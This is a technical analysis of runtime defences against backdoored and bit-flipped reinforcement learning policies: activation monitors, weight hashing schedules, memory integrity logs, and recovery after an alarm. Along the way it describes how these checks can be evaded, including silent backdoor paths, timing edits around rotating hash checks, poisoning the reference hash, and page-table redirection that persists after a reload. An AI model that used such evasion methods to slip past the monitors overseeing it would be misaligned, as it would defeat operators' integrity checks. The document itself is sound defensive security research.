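Vyas and colleagues tried nine pairs of percentiles, with 80 thresholds each. The best combination flagged 92% of triggered episodes and 3% of clean ones, for an F1 score of 0.94. They also report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random triggered episode gets a higher count than a random clean one. The highest AUC was 0.98, though Vyas's thesis gives 0.96 for the pair with the best F1 score.

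These results are promising but probably overstate how well the detector would work in practice. Picking the best of 720 combinations requires triggered episodes, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger doesn't have. Vyas also suggests building filters from the neurons that differ most between triggered and clean steps, but this requires triggered episodes too. The description of the count is also unclear, because a count over 64 neurons cannot exceed the threshold of 80 unless the detector counts some neurons more than once.

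The F1 score also does not show how the detector performs when triggers are rare. The two rates correspond to a score of 0.94 if half the episodes contain the trigger. If only one episode in 1,000 does, the detector would raise about 30 false alarms for every correct one.

It is also unclear how quickly the detector raises the alarm. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors*, a Bentham's Gaze blog post about the detector, gives the example of a self-driving car that hands control to the human driver when the trigger appears. But the published rates are for whole episodes, so they do not show whether the alarm comes before the agent steps into the lava.

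The detector needs little computation once it is running, but gathering the clean data can take a while. Playing 10,000 Atari episodes of roughly 1,000 steps each would take nearly eight days at normal speed. Fewer episodes might be enough, since they are much longer than those in MiniGrid. The defender would also have to repeat the measurements whenever the agent learned something new.

### InfrectroRL and InfRLhammer remain untested

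Vyas tested InfrectroRL and InfRLhammer against BIRD and SHINE, the two defences that retrain the agent, but not against Neural Watchdog. The thesis leaves activation monitoring to future work.

InfrectroRL would be hard to find by counting neurons outside their limits. The example policy's fully connected layer has 512 neurons, and about 20 would be outside their limits on an ordinary screen. The trigger adds one more, the neuron on the hidden path. A detector that monitored only 64 randomly chosen neurons would have a one-in-eight chance of including that neuron.

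Measuring how far each neuron's output strays from its normal range should work much better. The path neuron outputs zero on every clean screen and 172.8 when the trigger appears, so a separate limit for each neuron would easily catch it. However, some harmless neurons also output zero almost always, and they would cause false alarms when they became active. The attacker could lower the amplification to avoid detection, but a weaker signal might no longer force the chosen action.

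Whether a detector would catch InfRLhammer is harder to predict, because the attack changes the policy's calculations even on clean screens. The detector might notice this shift without any trigger if the defender measured the normal activations before the attack, but the shift would count as normal if those measurements came afterwards.

### What a monitor can see before the trigger

While InfrectroRL's backdoor path outputs zero, every other neuron gives the same result as in a copy of the policy without the path, so no monitor of activations or actions can distinguish the two. If a backdoor stays fully silent like this, such a monitor cannot detect it until the backdoor activates.

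Suppose an attacker writes this edit into memory at 9:00 and shows the trigger at 15:00. A program that hashes the loaded weights once a minute would find the change by 9:01, but a checker network or an activation monitor could not react until 15:00. If the edit was already in the file when the operator computed the reference hash, the hash would keep matching, and the only alarm would come from the checker or monitor at 15:00.

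Weight limits are an exception because they apply to the stored weights, so they can expose a weight of 12 at any time. They would not help against a backdoor added during training, because the limits would be based on weights that already included any abnormal ones.

The late alarm can still be useful if it comes before the agent acts. A checker network can finish within the 67 milliseconds the Atari agent has for each decision, so the device can hold back a suspicious action. With the eight-in-ten rule, several wrong actions would get through before the alarm, which may be tolerable in Space Invaders but not in a car. Acting on a single disagreement would avoid this delay but interrupt the agent about once a second.

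The main reason to accept these drawbacks is that such monitors can find backdoors that no memory check can. Neural Watchdog's 92% result was for a backdoor learned in training, with a trigger made of ordinary scenery. An attacker who knew about the detector could try to train the agent to keep its activations within normal limits, and it is unclear how well the detector would work against that agent.

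### Aegis makes flips less effective

*Aegis*, by Wang and colleagues, defends against bit flips without detecting them. It attaches small extra classifiers to a network's hidden layers, so that the network can answer from one of them without running the remaining layers. The device randomly chooses which of these classifiers are available for each input. Flipping bits in the last layer therefore has no effect on inputs answered earlier, and the attacker cannot predict which inputs those will be. Wang and colleagues also train the extra classifiers with simulated bit flips, leaving the original weights unchanged.

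Aegis cut the success rate of targeted attacks by a factor of 5 to 10 on two image classifiers and four datasets. With Aegis in place, the backdoor attack ProFlip needed 35 times as many bit flips to reach the same success rate. The extra flips make the attack more work to carry out and leave more changes for a memory check to find.

A small policy has fewer places to put exits. Only five layers of the example network affect its actions, and an exit after the first would have to choose a move from very simple image features. Random exits could also make the agent play less consistently, and Wang and colleagues measured classification accuracy, not return. Aegis raises no alarm, so the flipped bits stay in memory until the operator reloads the policy or another check finds them.

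## How often to check and what to do after an alarm

The example Atari policy makes 15 decisions a second, so if a check takes ten seconds to detect an altered weight, the policy can take 150 bad actions first. Checking more often shortens the delay but uses more processor time. Vyas claims that continuous runtime surveillance is generally infeasible for large-scale or real-time deployments, but gives no measurement. Published hash speeds make it possible to test the claim.

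### Detection delay and the gap before use

Detection delay is the time, or number of decisions, between a change to the weights and the alarm. An attacker can evade a check by changing a weight after the check but before the policy uses it. Li and colleagues cite DeepHammer, a bit-flip attack carried out at run time, as a way around defences that check only periodically.

Checking every read removes the gap between checking data and using it, because the machine verifies the same bytes that it uses. MAC engines, RADAR's two-bit checksum and the hardware checker of Rahaman and colleagues all do this.

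*Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) proposes something similar for language models. A server stores intermediate results for text it has already processed so later requests can reuse them. The defence hashes each stored block when it is complete and again at every reuse. It copies the block to the main processor for hashing, which leaves a short gap between the check and the GPU's use of the original. The first hash also has to wait until the model finishes its current run, so any bit that flips before then becomes part of the reference value.

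### A full pass or a rotating one

Without special hardware, a program can hash the whole policy at every decision. At an assumed 1 GB per second, this takes 6.75 of the 67 milliseconds available. If the device computes the action, then hashes the weights, and only then carries out the action, any flip that affected the calculation is still in memory during the hash, so the device can detect it and withhold the action. To evade this check, an attacker would have to change the weights and restore them within a single decision, which Rowhammer is far too slow to do.

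A rotating pass spreads the hashing over many decisions. If the device hashes 16 of the policy's 1,649 pages at each decision, the check takes 0.07 milliseconds per decision and covers every page in 104 decisions. The device then detects a change after 3.5 seconds on average and 6.9 seconds at worst. The reference hashes, one per group of 16 pages, take up 3.3 kB. The delay would be harmless in most games, but a car at 108 km/h travels 208 metres in 6.9 seconds.

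This may still be fast enough to stop a Rowhammer attack before it finishes. Roy and colleagues needed about 32 seconds to hammer one page, and the check completes four rounds in that time. An attacker who hammers one page at a time would therefore trigger the alarm before finishing the second page. FlipVLA would need to hammer more pages than that, because the weights of the one first-layer channel it takes over fill five or six pages.

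An attacker who can write to memory directly is harder to catch. If pages are checked in a fixed order, the attacker can restore a page just before its check and alter it again just afterwards. An edit confined to one group of pages could be active 99% of the time without ever causing an alarm. Checking pages in a new secret order each round prevents this, but a page may then be checked first in one round and last in the next, which raises the mean delay to 4.0 seconds and the worst to 13.9 seconds.

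### Verifying a log of reads afterwards

The fourth option is to let the processor use data immediately and verify many reads together later. Suh, Clarke and colleagues, in *Hardware Mechanisms for Memory Integrity Checking*, designed such a scheme at MIT for general-purpose processors. The chip keeps a counter and two short hashes, W for everything it has written to memory and R for everything it has read back:

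W = ⊕ H_K(a, v, t) over all writes

R = ⊕ H_K(a, v, t) over all reads

H_K is a hash with a secret key, a is the address, v is the data and t is a time stamp from the counter. Because ⊕ gives the same result in any order, the chip can update each hash as it goes without storing the log.

1. When the chip writes a block to memory, it increases the counter, stores the new time stamp next to the block, and adds the entry to W.
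2. When it reads a block, it adds the data and time stamp it received to R. It raises an alarm at once if the time stamp is later than the counter.
3. When a block leaves the on-chip cache, the chip gives it a new time stamp and another entry in W, even if the data have not changed.
4. To verify, the chip reads every block still in memory, so that each write has a matching read, and compares W with R.

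Suppose the chip writes 5 to address A at time 1, and an attacker changes it to 13. W contains the entry (A, 5, 1), but the next read adds (A, 13, 1) to R, so the hashes of W and R no longer match. Restoring an old value also fails, because its time stamp is out of date.

Suh and colleagues simulated nine standard programs on a 1 GHz processor. The log slowed them by less than 5% in most cases and 15% at worst, not counting the final verification. An integrity tree, which verifies every read immediately, typically slowed them by 20% to 30%, and by up to about 50% with a small cache. The log needed 6.25% extra memory, compared with 33% for the tree.

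The final verification is slow because the chip has to read all the protected memory. In the simulations, the log had less overhead than the tree only when the chip verified no more than once every 100,000 to 1,000,000 memory accesses. A processor that fetches the whole example policy from DRAM for each decision makes 105,483 accesses, so the break-even interval between checks is one to ten decisions. A hierarchical version shortens this interval by rereading only the parts of memory used since the last check, and its overhead is usually 5% to 10%.

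The log suits a calculation that produces its result at the end. Suh and colleagues give the example of a customer who rents a stranger's computer and needs proof that it ran a program correctly. The computer can verify the log just before it signs the answer, and it doesn't matter which read went wrong. But an agent produces a result with every action, so if it verifies the log once a minute, it may take 900 actions based on a corrupted policy before it detects the corruption.

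The log adds little protection for a deployed policy. Suh and colleagues found that plain MACs add about as little overhead as the log. They accepted MACs only for program instructions, which never change, but a finished policy's weights don't change either. The log is more useful for an agent that keeps learning on an ordinary processor, because the processor could verify the log before signing each new version of the policy.

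The table compares the four schedules for the example policy, assuming 1 GB per second for the two software passes.

| Schedule | Work per decision | Worst delay | Gap between check and use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every read | Built into each read | Less than one decision | None |
| Full pass | 6.75 ms | About one decision | None if the hash comes between calculation and action |
| Rotating pass, 16 pages | 0.07 ms | 6.9 s | Up to 6.9 s |
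| Log, verified once a minute | A few per cent more running time | About 60 s | Use comes first |

### Hash speeds on two processors

eBACS (2026), a public collection of speed measurements for cryptographic software, gives figures that can replace the assumed 1 GB per second. On a 3 GHz Intel PC processor from 2018, eBACS lists the hash function BLAKE3 at 0.96 clock cycles per byte, or 3.1 GB per second. A server core at the same clock speed should do about as well, and a server can have 64 of them. On a 1 GHz ARM Cortex-A9, an embedded processor from 2011, eBACS lists SHA-256 at 16.09 cycles per byte, or 62 MB per second.

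If a policy takes up S bytes, the processor hashes v bytes per second, and the check may use a fraction f of its time, a rotating pass has a worst delay of

T = S / (f × v)

The number of decisions per second cancels out because a faster loop leaves less time for each partial check but runs more of them. In the last two columns, f is 5% of one core. The robot model has seven billion 16-bit weights.

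| Processor and hash | Full pass, example policy | Full pass, robot model | Worst delay, example policy | Worst delay, robot model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed 1 GB/s | 6.75 ms | 14 s | 0.14 s | 4.7 minutes |
| Intel PC, BLAKE3 | 2.2 ms | 4.5 s | 0.04 s | 1.5 minutes |
| ARM Cortex-A9, SHA-256 | 109 ms | 3.8 minutes | 2.2 s | 75 minutes |

The two processors run different hash functions, which accounts for part of the difference, and newer embedded chips often have special instructions for SHA-256. The measurements use messages of at most 18 kB, which fit in the processor's cache. Fetching 14 GB from DRAM could slow BLAKE3 down, but the ARM chip hashes so slowly that memory is unlikely to slow it further.

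A simpler check, RADAR, helps on small processors. Li and colleagues simulated ResNet-18 on eight embedded ARM cores at 1 GHz. The time each check added implies a rate of about 195 MB per second for RADAR and 37 MB per second for the CRC. At RADAR's rate, checking an 8-bit version of the example policy would take 9 milliseconds.

The robot model has more time per calculation than the Atari agent, because the models that Zhao and colleagues attacked predict eight actions at once. If we assume the robot carries out ten actions a second, it needs a new prediction every 0.8 seconds. Hashing 14 GB in that time would fully occupy six of the PC cores, which is possible on a server but not on most robots.

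The weights of such a model usually sit in GPU memory, so the GPU should do the hashing. It already has to read all 14 GB for every prediction. A separate hashing pass would at most double that memory traffic, and hashing the weights as they are read for the prediction would add almost none. Nobody seems to have measured how fast a GPU can hash a robot model while running it.

### Is continuous checking infeasible?

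The claim is wrong for the Atari agents in Vyas's own experiments. A PC can hash the entire example policy at every decision with 3% of one core. A full hash takes longer than a decision on the Cortex-A9, but the processor can hash the policy a part at a time and cover all of it in 2.2 seconds, using 5% of its time.

The next table gives the largest policy, in 32-bit weights, that each processor can hash completely at every decision using 10% of one core.

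| Decisions per second | Intel PC, BLAKE3 | ARM Cortex-A9, SHA-256 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 million | 1.6 million |
| 15 | 5.2 million | 104,000 |
| 100 | 780,000 | 16,000 |
| 1,000 | 78,000 | 1,600 |

The claim therefore holds for full software checks at every decision when the model has billions of weights, or when a policy the size of the Atari network runs on a slow embedded chip. It also holds for fast control loops unless the policy is small. It doesn't hold for rotating passes if the operator can accept a delay of seconds, or of a minute or two for the robot model. Hardware checks avoid most of the problem, since several accelerator designs verify every read with an overhead of a few per cent in simulation.

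Vyas may have had other kinds of surveillance in mind, such as watching for programs that hammer memory, and the overhead of that surveillance can't be estimated from hash speeds. But in the same thesis, Vyas calls for lightweight defences that work while the agent is running, and proposes Neural Watchdog, which monitors neurons in real time.

### Setting suspect weights to zero

Li and colleagues write that after an alarm, a system can halt, wait for a clean copy of the weights, or hand over to a secondary system. They preferred to set the affected group of weights to zero because it takes almost no time. They tested this on image classifiers, and there are several reasons to expect worse results from an agent.

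Small losses of accuracy can add up. RADAR's repair left ResNet-18 nine points below its original accuracy. If zeroing changed 9% of an agent's decisions at random, only 24% of one-second periods would have no changed decisions. The changes can also reinforce each other. In Pong, losing some of the weights that favour moving up would make the paddle drift down, and the agent would soon face positions it rarely saw in training.

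Zeroing is also meant for damage that consists of a few scattered weights with extreme values. InfrectroRL instead rewrites all 3,136 connections into one neuron of the fully connected layer. With 8-bit weights, groups of 512 and an interleaving distance of 3,136, every group in that layer contains exactly one of these connections. If each changed by about ten quantization steps, RADAR's two-bit checksum would flag around 8% of the groups, and zeroing would remove that share of the layer. The nine-bit version would flag nearly every group, and zeroing them would leave a policy whose actions depend on fixed biases rather than on the screen.

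Removing only the hidden path works much better. In Vyas's tests on four Atari games, policies without the path scored about as well as unmodified ones. That repair requires identifying the neurons the attacker took over, which a checksum over interleaved weights does not do. An operator who plans to rely on zeroing should first zero random groups and measure the agent's return over many episodes.

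### Reloading a clean copy

Reloading restores the exact weights, and for a small policy it is fast. Copying 6.75 MB from flash storage at 100 MB per second takes 68 milliseconds, about as long as one decision. Copying only the affected group of 16 pages takes less than a millisecond. Reloading the whole robot model from a drive at 2 GB per second takes 7 seconds. With a separate reference hash for each megabyte, the robot could replace just the damaged megabyte in half a millisecond, and the hashes would take up 448 kB.

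The device should hash the clean copy before using it. If that hash doesn't match the reference value either, the reference value may be damaged. The device also needs to place the weights in different memory rows, because the attacker already knows which cells flip in the old rows.

Reloading the weights into the same virtual addresses can leave InfRLhammer's redirection in place. In the earlier example, the page table maps page 700 to frame 5,708, where page 708 belongs. The loader copies page 700 into that frame and then overwrites it with page 708, so the policy again reads page 708's weights instead of page 700's. Besides reloading the weights, the system also has to build new page-table entries, for instance by restarting the program.

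Other schemes reconstruct the data instead of copying it. The defence for language-model servers discards a block that fails its check and computes it again from the weights, which works only if the weights are clean. In Rahaman and colleagues' scheme, the hardware raises the alarm and software then repairs the weights from check bits hidden inside them. Their threat model includes an attacker who has compromised the software that handles the weights, and such an attacker might also be able to stop the repair.

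Reloading a clean policy does not undo the actions of the altered one. If the agent has already driven into the wrong lane, the clean policy has to recover from there.

### Fallback controllers and stopping

While the device reloads, a fallback controller has to run the machine. It can be much simpler than the policy because it only has to keep things safe for a short time. In Pong, it could move the paddle toward the ball. A robot arm could hold its position, and a car could brake gently in its lane. Such rules may fit into a few kilobytes of read-only or on-chip memory, where Rowhammer can't flip bits. The fallback should share no weights with the policy, and it should read the sensors directly, since a compromised program could pass it false observations.

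A robot that predicts eight actions at once can also finish its last verified sequence while it reloads the weights, if the device verifies them before releasing each prediction. Without that check, one bad prediction commits the robot to eight bad actions.

Li and colleagues mention a secondary system but did not test one, and apparently nobody has tested a fallback controller against a backdoored reinforcement learning policy. The handover is likely to be the difficult part, because the fallback may take control in a situation that the altered policy has already made dangerous.

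Stopping the agent is the simplest response after an alarm and works well for a robot arm on a factory floor, but it is dangerous for a drone in flight. If the agent defends a computer network, the application Vyas mainly has in mind, stopping it could help an intruder by removing that defense.

### Using alarms to disable the agent

Setting off an alarm is much easier than planting a backdoor, because flipping one bit anywhere in the policy is enough. An attacker who cannot control the agent may therefore try to disable it. If they flip one bit every 32 seconds and each alarm leads to a full reload, the Atari agent would lose 0.2% of its time. The robot model, which takes 7 seconds to reload, would lose about a fifth, and a GPU that needs a 20-minute reset after each error would hardly run at all.

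Monitors of the agent's behaviour are even easier to abuse, because the attacker doesn't need access to memory. An unusual object in front of the camera may set off an alarm by pushing enough neurons outside their normal limits or by making a checker network disagree with the policy. If the fallback controller is weaker than the policy, the attacker can force a switch to it and then exploit its weakness.

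Ignoring alarms would let a real backdoor through, so the device should respond to each one in a way that disrupts operation as little as possible, and escalate if alarms continue. After the first alarm, it could save the altered page as evidence, load a replacement into a different part of memory, and keep running. After several in an hour, it could switch to the fallback, block other programs from sharing the memory, or move the policy to another machine. The first response to an alarm from a statistical monitor should be milder than the response to a hash mismatch. A single disagreement might justify hashing the weights immediately, but not shutting down.
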